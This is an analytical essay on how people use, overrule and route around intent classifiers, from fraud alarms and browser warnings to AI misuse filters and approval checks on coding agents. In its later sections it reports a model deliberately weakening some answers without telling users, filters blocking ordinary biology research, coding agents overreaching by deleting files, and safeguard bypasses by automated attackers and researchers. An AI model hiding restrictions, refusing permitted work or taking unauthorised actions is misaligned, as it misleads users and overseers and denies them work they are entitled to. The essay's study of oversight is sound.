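The researchers' main measure was the total loss from wrong decisions, divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value, to allow for fees and for the further fraud that lax checks attract. They counted declining a genuine payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value, because many customers pay with another card and few leave for good. On those figures, declining a payment is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or 21%.

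| | Jesus: accuracy | Jesus: time | Amarasinghe: accuracy | Amarasinghe: revenue lost | Amarasinghe: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and real explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s |
| Data, score and meaningless explanation | – | – | 81–83% | 9.0–9.7% | 56–62 s |

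The first study is only weak evidence that showing the score harms accuracy and that explanations partly undo the harm. The fall from 62% to 51% was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08), and the apparent recovery with explanations was not significant. Half the payments in the study were fraudulent, but analysts who saw the score declined only about 22%, perhaps because they expected fraud to be as rare as in their normal work. Approving every payment would have been 50% accurate, almost the same as their result.

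In the more realistic study, the score made the analysts faster and raised their accuracy from 77% to 82%. But accuracy is a poor guide here too, because someone who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time. With the score, the analysts still caught roughly half of the fraud and declined fewer genuine payments. The revenue lost hardly changed, because missed fraud adds much more to it than declined genuine payments do. Approving everything would still have been worse, losing about 13% of the revenue if fraudulent and genuine payments were of similar size.

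Much of the time saved may have come from a drop in escalations, from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%. Each escalation adds ten minutes, so the drop would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment if the published averages include that time.

None of the three explanation methods significantly changed the revenue lost or the accuracy compared with showing the score alone, and together they slowed the analysts down. Meaningless explanations led to similar results. The analysts could tell that these were worse, since they rated the information much lower, but they didn't escalate more payments to compensate.

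Explanations made the analysts more certain of their decisions, from 24% reported as certain with the score alone to 36% with LIME, although the average loss was highest with LIME. In the first study, the same fact appeared in about 90% of LIME's lists. A fact that appears in nearly every explanation, like the malware detector's constant 100% confidence, can't do much to distinguish one case from another.

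The second study deserves more weight because its conditions were closer to the job, but it has limits. Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, and they went through the main stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. They also got no feedback, though they said they do at work. Real thieves made the fraudulent payments, which is rare in this research, but the payments were old, so the thieves could not respond to the new displays. The results cover only the middle of the score range, and a score might help more when it is very high or very low.

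### What security analysts want from an explanation

Security analysts still ask for explanations. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted each alert to come with a short reason, its context and a next step. Few cared how much weight the model gave each fact. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." Senior analysts, who investigate incidents in depth, wanted more detail than the juniors who first sort the alerts.

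The explanations they described differ from the lists in the fraud studies. An analyst can check "The sender's domain appears on a list of known malicious sites" in seconds, and it bears directly on whether the email is an attack, whereas "The sender's domain raised the score by 12 points" describes the model. If explanations help at all, it is probably by making the evidence quicker to check. The fraud studies couldn't test this well because the analysts could already see the transaction data on the same screen.

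Rastogi and colleagues used the interviews to draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. The curve summarises how people described their trust, so it can't show whether more trust would have been deserved. Participants were willing to accept explained outputs from a less accurate model if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That could be reasonable if the evidence is easy to check, but dangerous if the evidence only looks convincing.

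A small pilot with ten alerts compared basic explanations with ones adapted to the analyst's role. The adapted explanations cut the average time per alert from 4.1 minutes to 3.3, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. But a closer match is an improvement only when the model's confidence is justified. After thieves or hackers change their methods, the score may be wrong, and an analyst whose trust follows it exactly will be wrong in the same cases.

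### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any answer, including wrong ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied what happens when an attacker can change the explanation but not the answer. Their 205 participants each saw 40 questions from fields such as medicine, business, history and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for the other 30, where the explanation was designed to persuade. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

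Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

That comparison probably exaggerates how easily explanations fool people. Someone who spots a mistake is likely to say they used their own knowledge, which leaves mostly unnoticed mistakes in the other group. Across all cases, trust fell when the answer was wrong, by 0.5 to 0.6 points among people with university degrees and by about 0.2 among those with less education.

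The effect of difficulty doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on the reasons people gave. On easy questions, people gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. Persuasive explanations therefore seem to work best where people are least able to check them and most need a classifier's help.

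The researchers measured trust rather than decisions, and nobody lost money by believing a wrong answer. The questions also did not involve judging intent. An investigator can test a convincing explanation by calling the cardholder, whereas these participants could only compare it with what they already knew. Still, a bank that has a language model write reasons for its alarms should not take investigators' approval of those reasons as evidence that the alarms are right.

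### Pauses and arguments for the other side

Some researchers have tried to make people think harder when their trust is likely to mislead them. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had members of the public answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's advice with a confidence score, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

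People's trust after one problem was related to what they did on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The AI's confidence scores for each case were calibrated in the doctors' task, but this was not enough to prevent either mistake.

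The researchers then had the system give reasons for its advice when trust was low, and a counter-explanation of why the advice might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced the combined rate of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice by up to 38%, and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Making users pause before continuing reduced the acceptance of wrong advice but not the rejection of right advice. This makes sense because a pause gives people time to doubt the advice without giving them new reasons to accept it.

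A ten-second pause on each of the 1,089 alarms in the payment example would add up to about three hours. Slowing people down also doesn't guarantee better thinking. Irrelevant explanations added about eleven seconds to the fraud analysts' average time per payment and didn't improve their decisions.

A counter-explanation requires someone to produce a plausible argument against an output that is usually right, and an investigator who finds it convincing may let a thief go. If people can't tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one on hard cases, they may also struggle to judge a counter-explanation.

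It is also hard to know when to step in. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people about their trust after every problem, which would be tiresome in a job with dozens of alarms a day. They tried to infer trust from how people used the system, but the estimates weren't accurate enough. High trust isn't necessarily a mistake, and interrupting someone who rightly trusts a good classifier only wastes their time. A bank might do better to trigger the pause when the stakes are high, for instance when an investigator is about to block a card or release an unusually large payment.

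## When do people route around a classifier?

People route around a classifier when they avoid, disable or weaken it instead of accepting or contesting its decisions. Scores and explanations don't help if people stop consulting the classifier or hide their activity from it. Operators, who run the classifier or deal with its alarms, can mute it, raise its threshold, add exceptions or switch off its automatic responses. The people it judges can reword a message, pay with another card or leave the service.

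An operator has to infer whether a flagged person means harm, but the person already knows. An honest customer whose payment fails can be certain that the classifier is wrong this time, even if it is very accurate on average.

### Operators who mute alarms

An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that security teams struggle to write a rule for every new threat while keeping the rules useful. If a rule constantly raises alerts, "nobody's got the time to review all of them", so the team has in effect muted the rule even though it is still running. Teams often write such rules in a hurry and then have no time to improve them.

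The official remedy is tuning, or adjusting rules to suit a particular network. One manager described going through past alarms with customers, who would reply, "we sort of want to know about this but we sort of don't". The same manager couldn't turn off a rule that flagged furniture sales as database attacks, because it was also used to detect real ones.

Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks could also pass doubtful alarms on to the customer. Interviewees said these analysts raised many alarms to be safe, partly because they feared fines or looking incompetent. This protects the analyst, but the customer then has to check the alarms and may start ignoring the firm's warnings.

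Muting some alarms can still be sensible. Suppose that 300 of the 1,089 alarms in the payment example come from one travel agency, and only three of those are fraud. Phoning about all 300 costs 1,500 dollars and saves 600, so the bank is better off exempting that agency. If thieves discover the exception and start buying plane tickets, it will cost the bank more than it saves once it hides eight frauds, but by then nobody is checking those alarms. The bank could keep phoning about a random tenth of them, at a cost of about 150 dollars. If the number of frauds rose from three to 30, those calls would find about three, instead of usually finding none.

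Other workarounds remove a whole layer of protection. Target's staff had switched off automatic malware deletion before the 2013 breach, and some developers let AI coding tools take any action without asking. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews show why security staff use such workarounds, but not how often they do so or how many attacks the muted rules would have caught.

### Browser warnings that people ignored

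Someone who sees a browser warning is in the same position as an operator, because the browser judges the website and leaves the decision to them. Browser makers can count how often people go ahead anyway, so there is much better field evidence about these warnings than about muted alarms.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed in May and June 2013. Malware and phishing warnings appeared for pages on Google's Safe Browsing list, which covers sites that spread malicious software or trick people into giving away information. Certificate warnings appeared when a site failed a fixed check of its identity. A failure can mean somebody is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set something up wrongly.

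| Share of warnings that people clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

(The Firefox figure for certificates comes from people using a pre-release version.)

People mostly heeded warnings that were nearly always right and often ignored those that were often wrong. Ignoring a certificate warning can be rational. If leaving the page causes someone $1 worth of trouble and an interception would cost $1,000, heeding the warning is worthwhile only if more than one in 1,000 such warnings is real. Akhawe and Felt accept that clicking through false certificate warnings may be safe, but they worry that people who see many of them will start ignoring real ones too.

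The gap between the browsers is weaker evidence about their users than it seems, partly because Firefox remembered a person's decision to trust a certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who left one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let people bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal. That restriction could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap.

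Making a warning harder to dismiss didn't seem to matter much. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. Technical skill didn't guarantee caution. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more expert than average, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Some of the Linux users may have been studying the sites.

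### Why familiar sites are different

People were about twice as likely to ignore a malware warning about a site they had visited before as one about a new site. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues examined 3.9 million Chrome warnings from early 2014. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history and 13.1% of warnings about new sites. The daily rate varied from 16% to 54% for familiar sites, but only from 9% to 17% for new ones.

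The researchers also showed examples of warnings to 1,397 people online. Many thought the warning was probably a mistake because a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware. That would be a sensible use of base rates if the warnings were often wrong, but Safe Browsing had very few false positives. Respondents didn't seem to realise that attackers can take over a reputable site for a few days. If attackers choose sites because people trust them, a site's good record is weak evidence that it is safe now.

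Outside confirmation may overcome this trust. In February 2013 an attack on an advertising network led to warnings on popular sites, including YouTube. News outlets told people to heed the warnings, social media posts confirmed that others were seeing them, and the share of warnings that people clicked through fell from 15% to 8%. This was a single incident, so the news reports may not have been the cause.

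Google kept the option to proceed past malware warnings because, as Almuhimedi and colleagues explain, people might otherwise switch off Safe Browsing altogether or open the site in another browser that doesn't block it. A classifier that people can overrule in a single case may therefore protect them better than one they have to disable to get past a warning.

### Newer warnings

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning. Users' reasons for heeding or ignoring the warning varied with the situation, and no single failing, such as habit, explained most bad decisions. A single design change is therefore unlikely to persuade everyone.

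Explaining a warning at greater length doesn't seem to make people more likely to heed it. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a large field study in which researchers sent employees simulated phishing emails. The group that saw no warnings clicked on 3,964 links, compared with 1,427 for the group that saw short warnings and 1,289 for the group that saw detailed ones. The difference between short and detailed warnings wasn't statistically significant.

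Telling people how certain the classifier is may help more. In 2024 Chrome split its download warnings into two levels, based on an AI malware detector's verdicts. "Suspicious" files, where the verdict has lower confidence, get a grey triangle, and "dangerous" files, where confidence and the risk of harm are both high, get a red stop sign (9to5Google, 2024). Google (2024) reported that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them more quickly after the redesign. But the redesign also changed the wording and gave the warnings more space, so the improvement may not come from showing confidence levels.

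### Customers and creators who are judged

When a bank wrongly declines a payment, the customer usually wants the purchase more than an explanation. They can try again, phone the bank, use another card or shop elsewhere. If many use another card, as the retailer in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study assumed, the shop often still gets its money, and the bank that issued the first card bears much of the cost of the false alarm. If the customer keeps using the second card, the first bank's records show only that they now spend less on its card.

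People often change the wording of their online posts because of what they believe a filter does. On TikTok, for example, many write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they think the platform hides posts that contain the plain word. They can rarely find out whether this is true, because a video that few people watch may have been caught by a filter or may just not interest viewers. Once they stop using the plain word, they also stop testing their belief, so a mistaken one can last for years. Someone looking for help with suicidal thoughts may also miss posts that avoid the word "suicide".

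### Requests that went to a weaker AI model

AI companies have recently tried a milder response than blocking. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that look for potential misuse. If a request seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

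Most of the sessions the classifiers intervene in are probably harmless. If they intervened in 4% of sessions, and one session in 10,000 came from someone who meant harm, at least 399 of every 400 affected sessions would be harmless. That base rate is a guess, but it would have to be more than 200 times higher for most interventions to catch someone who meant harm.

The biology filter hardly judged intent. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because people who mean harm can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Some ordinary research also looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Biologists' blocked requests were therefore often benign triggers, like the alarms about outdated Java.

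Users were angriest about a restriction they couldn't see. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. But a hidden restriction can reduce trust in far more answers than it changes, because anyone doing such work who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether it was deliberately weakened. Users also can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

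Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open AI models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Anthropic apologised within a day or so and said it would make the restriction visible. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Most of these complaints concern the policy or the difficulty of testing the model, so we can't infer from them how much legitimate work the filters interrupted.

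In a statement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. An attacker who gets a notice learns which attempts failed. The company can respond by blocking a wider range of requests, but this interrupts honest users more often.

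By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology classifier's instructions and retrained it, which cut biology interventions by about 85% in its tests. Moving the threshold would also reduce interventions, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly got through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not. The company acknowledged that professional biologists still couldn't use the model for their research.

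### Appeals and verified access

People who think Anthropic's classifier has made a mistake can send feedback, or submit an appeal form if they use the model through its API. These reports help the company adjust the classifier but may not help the person finish the task. Rewording the request may not help either. Anthropic says the checks on its later Opus 5 and 5.5 models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user never typed can trigger them.

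Companies offer verified access to people who run into the filter every day. Applicants prove who they are and what they work on, and get a model with looser restrictions. This gives the company evidence that the classifier can't get from the request, because a hired security tester and a criminal may ask exactly the same question.

Verification also changes the base rate. If one unverified user in 10,000 means harm but only one verified user in a million does, the same alarm is about 100 times less likely to be right about a verified user. The company can then reasonably set a higher threshold for verified users without unlocking everything. Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, distinguishes work such as writing ransomware, which stays blocked for everyone, from risky work with a clear defensive use, which verified users can do.

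These programmes have grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026), verified defenders had reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, and access to the more powerful Mythos models was still to come. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists separate programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for that model. OpenAI has similar programmes. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes those for vetted security companies, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

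Verified access mostly helps people who belong to an eligible organisation. OpenAI's life science programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so a capable researcher working alone would have to look elsewhere. Users may also have to accept more monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, although some security customers can keep an existing exemption. Similar rules for Fable 5 led some independent testers to route around the system by withholding their confidential prompts.

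Verification establishes who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. A state weapons laboratory may employ real scientists with excellent credentials, and a criminal may steal a verified account. These accounts become more attractive to thieves as a company unlocks more for verified users.

### How workarounds distort what a classifier learns

When honest people avoid a classifier, it loses examples of the cases it gets wrong. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a certain word and 50 of them are harmful. If the people who wrote 800 of the harmless posts switch to another word, 50 of the remaining 200 posts are harmful, so the share rises from 5% to 25%. A classifier trained on those posts would treat the word as more suspicious. It would then flag more of the honest people who still use it, and some of them would switch too.

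Workarounds can also make honest people look like opponents. Suppose the bank declines all 1,089 flagged payments in the original example, which stops 90 thieves and 999 honest customers. If every thief tries another card but only one honest customer in ten does, 47% of the people who try again are thieves. At the checkout, blocking a payment is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 20%, so the bank should decline the second card as well. If customers get so used to false alarms that six in ten honest ones try again, only 13% of the people trying again are thieves, and the bank should let the payments through. A classifier trained on the old pattern would still decline these payments, turning away about 600 honest customers instead of 100.

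People can also route around AI filters. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that restarted or went back a few steps whenever a classifier blocked it. An honest programmer who rephrases a blocked question three times is doing a mild version of the same thing. Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals" when it tries to reduce false positives. If repeated rewording counted against an account, the users whom the filter had wrongly blocked most often could face the strictest checks.

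Other people's workarounds also hurt honest users. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique enabled only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The US government still imposed export controls after learning of it, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. The model returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique over 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

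People who leave a system may weaken it for others. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* explains that Chrome's detector on users' computers supplies results to the Safe Browsing list, which protects most mainstream browsers. If enough people turned the detector off after a few false alarms, some phishing sites would probably reach the list later.

Appeals can correct these distortions, but only if companies interpret them carefully. If one in twenty of the 999 wrongly declined customers complained, the bank would hear from about 50. If it assumed that everyone else it had declined was a thief, it would estimate the false-alarm share at about 5%, when the actual share is 92%. Some appeals are also dishonest, because thieves can complain too. Letting a random sample of blocked payments through, as described earlier, gives a less biased estimate.

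### When a workaround is reasonable

An operator can justify muting alarms that aren't worth the effort of checking, as long as someone keeps checking a sample of them. Someone deciding whether to click through a browser warning needs evidence about the site's current state. For example, an announcement from the site's owner that a certificate has expired is a better reason to proceed than years of visiting the site without trouble.

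An honest person who has been judged knows what they meant to do, so the classifier's accuracy hardly matters to them. They should care more about how routing around it affects other people. Paying with another card does little harm. A researcher can also choose a model with looser filters, and Anthropic itself offered one in Opus 5, whose classifiers it expected to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek. Borrowing a verified colleague's account is harder to justify, even for harmless work, because the company can no longer tell who is using it or distinguish an honest borrower from a malicious one.

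Many honest people choose a workaround because it is quicker than complaining. A customer whose card is declined can pay with another in a minute, whereas a complaint takes longer and mostly helps later customers. Companies can make correcting the classifier as easy as working around it. An employee who confirms an unusual login on their phone gets back to work in seconds, and the system also records that the login was genuine. A bank can likewise ask the cardholder to confirm a suspicious payment before declining it, though it should be more careful with large payments in case a thief has both the card and the phone.

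AI companies can't copy this so easily. A cardholder's phone is evidence that the payment is theirs, but anyone can tick a box saying they are a vaccine researcher.

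## Who should have the final say, the person or the classifier?

Organisations often let a person overrule an intent classifier to catch its mistakes, but the person can also overrule it when it is right. In experiments on lie detection, people did this so often that the classifier was more accurate on its own.

### Overruling a lie detector

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) trained a classifier on written descriptions of people's plans for the coming week, some true and some invented. Another 586 people judged 325 descriptions that the classifier hadn't trained on, using a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). One group started at 50 and never saw the classifier's verdict. The other two groups started from the verdict, but one could move the slider anywhere and the other could move it only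 up to 10 points.

| | Accuracy | Lies caught | True statements believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People with a 10-point limit | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could freely overrule the classifier did no better than people who never saw its verdict. Going by the published counts, they reversed 53% of its correct verdicts and 54% of its wrong ones, so they chose which verdicts to reverse about as well as chance. They tended to believe the writer, as did the judges in von Schenk's experiment.

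The 10-point limit meant that people in the third group could reverse a verdict only when the classifier was unsure. They corrected 23 wrong verdicts and spoiled 28 right ones. If a classifier's accuracy is A, reversals improve it only when

share of wrong verdicts reversed / share of right verdicts reversed > A / (1 − A)

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person overruling a classifier that is 69% accurate has to be at least 2.2 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one to avoid making the results worse. The third group's ratio was about 1.8. With a classifier that is 99% accurate, the ratio would have to be 99. So a reviewer who improves a mediocre classifier's results can, with the same skill, worsen an excellent one's.

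Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found a similar loss with a made-up lie detector. Their 373 participants saw a verdict and a confidence level beside each statement. One group's detector was right 89% of the time. It would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true statement 90% of the time, but people using it would do so only 76% of the time. The other group's detector was right 54% of the time, and people using it did not significantly improve on it.

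Participants moved furthest from the detector's verdict when it confidently accused someone. Reluctance to accuse is a more likely explanation than the slider's range, because people's changes didn't grow with the detector's confidence when the verdict was "truthful". The range could still explain part of the effect, since a slider near the end of its scale has more room to move back than to go further. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so people lost nothing by ignoring them. But they were wrong to reject accusations that were right about nine times in ten.

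### When a person adds information

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments tested the same design on two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People classifying bird photographs were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and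 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

The comparison is slightly harsh, because an organisation may not know in advance which of the two is better. Still, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, using AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers call this last result exploratory, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

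Most of these experiments gave the person and the AI the same case and asked both for an answer. The person can then help only by reading the case better than the AI does, and people usually don't when judging intent from text. In Wiczorek's experiment, even students who had a cue and could see the evidence did worse than the cue alone. A bank investigator can add new evidence by phoning the cardholder, but overruling the score after rereading the same payment record is more likely to introduce an error than correct one.

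### Approving what an AI agent does

A programmer who supervises a coding agent seems to have the best information of anyone, because they know what they wanted and a classifier has to infer it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. The usual danger is that it does more than the user wanted, for instance by deleting files it wrongly treats as unnecessary.

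Until recently, Claude Code asked by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 99% of the proposed actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve at least 99% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another way to write the program. But the rejections suggest that the same users will push back when a question is about what they want and is written in words they can understand.

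Researchers call it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of each step. They have a reason to click "approve", since the work stops until they do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as a session goes on, but leaves it for others to test.

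The prompts themselves can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, which even a well-rested user can't check from the prompt alone.

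### Rules that users write

Users can avoid prompts by writing rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions that the computer carries out directly). For 5% of users, the rule allowed any command. Another 43% had allowed everything run through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent to allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

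These rules are fixed and anyone can read them, but the first word of a command is weak evidence of whether the user authorised its effects. In practice, nearly half of these users had given the agent the final say.

Rules about consequences might work better than rules about commands. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions that a classifier referred to them. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

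| | Approve everything | Classifier refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest actions, mostly because they set 81% of their rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. That approval rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, but this selection effect can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions in total. The comparison wasn't fully random, because some later participants could join only the rules group, and the difference from the classifier group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

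The classifier in this study referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with three that the task required, and blocked none itself. If it had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every overreach but allowed only 73% of the required actions. When users decided, they stopped 54% of the overreach, and 97% of the required actions went ahead.

People may not have been wrong to approve these actions. Over 80% in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Someone who knowingly approves an extra action authorises it. Approvals are more worrying when the person didn't take in what they were approving, but a count of approvals can't distinguish these from knowing approvals.

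### A classifier that checks authorisation

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a classifier takes over most approvals. Auto mode became the default on some plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier, itself a language model, compares the user's messages with the action the agent is about to take. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block it. The request was vague, the deletion would be permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

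The check has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

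With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

If dangerous actions are rare, most of the classifier's blocks will be mistakes, as with fraud alarms. If we assume that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, then among a million actions the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. Only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

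Frequent false blocks would be intolerable at a checkout, where each one can lose a sale. In auto mode, a block doesn't usually interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job. If each retry costs 10 cents in computing and delay, and 2% of blocks are correct, blocking is worthwhile if a dangerous action would do more than $5 of damage on average. If each block instead used $2 of a programmer's time, the damage would have to exceed $100. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable from the same classifier when a program handles them than when a person does.

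Some of the 4,000 false blocks would do more harm than forcing a retry, because the agent might choose a worse method or leave part of the job undone. With so many false blocks, a block is also weak evidence that the classifier has prevented harm. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the company Gusto reports at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions, which the article presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, sessions with about 26 checked actions each would produce that figure even if none of the actions were dangerous.

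### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic then compared the classifier directly with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

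| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

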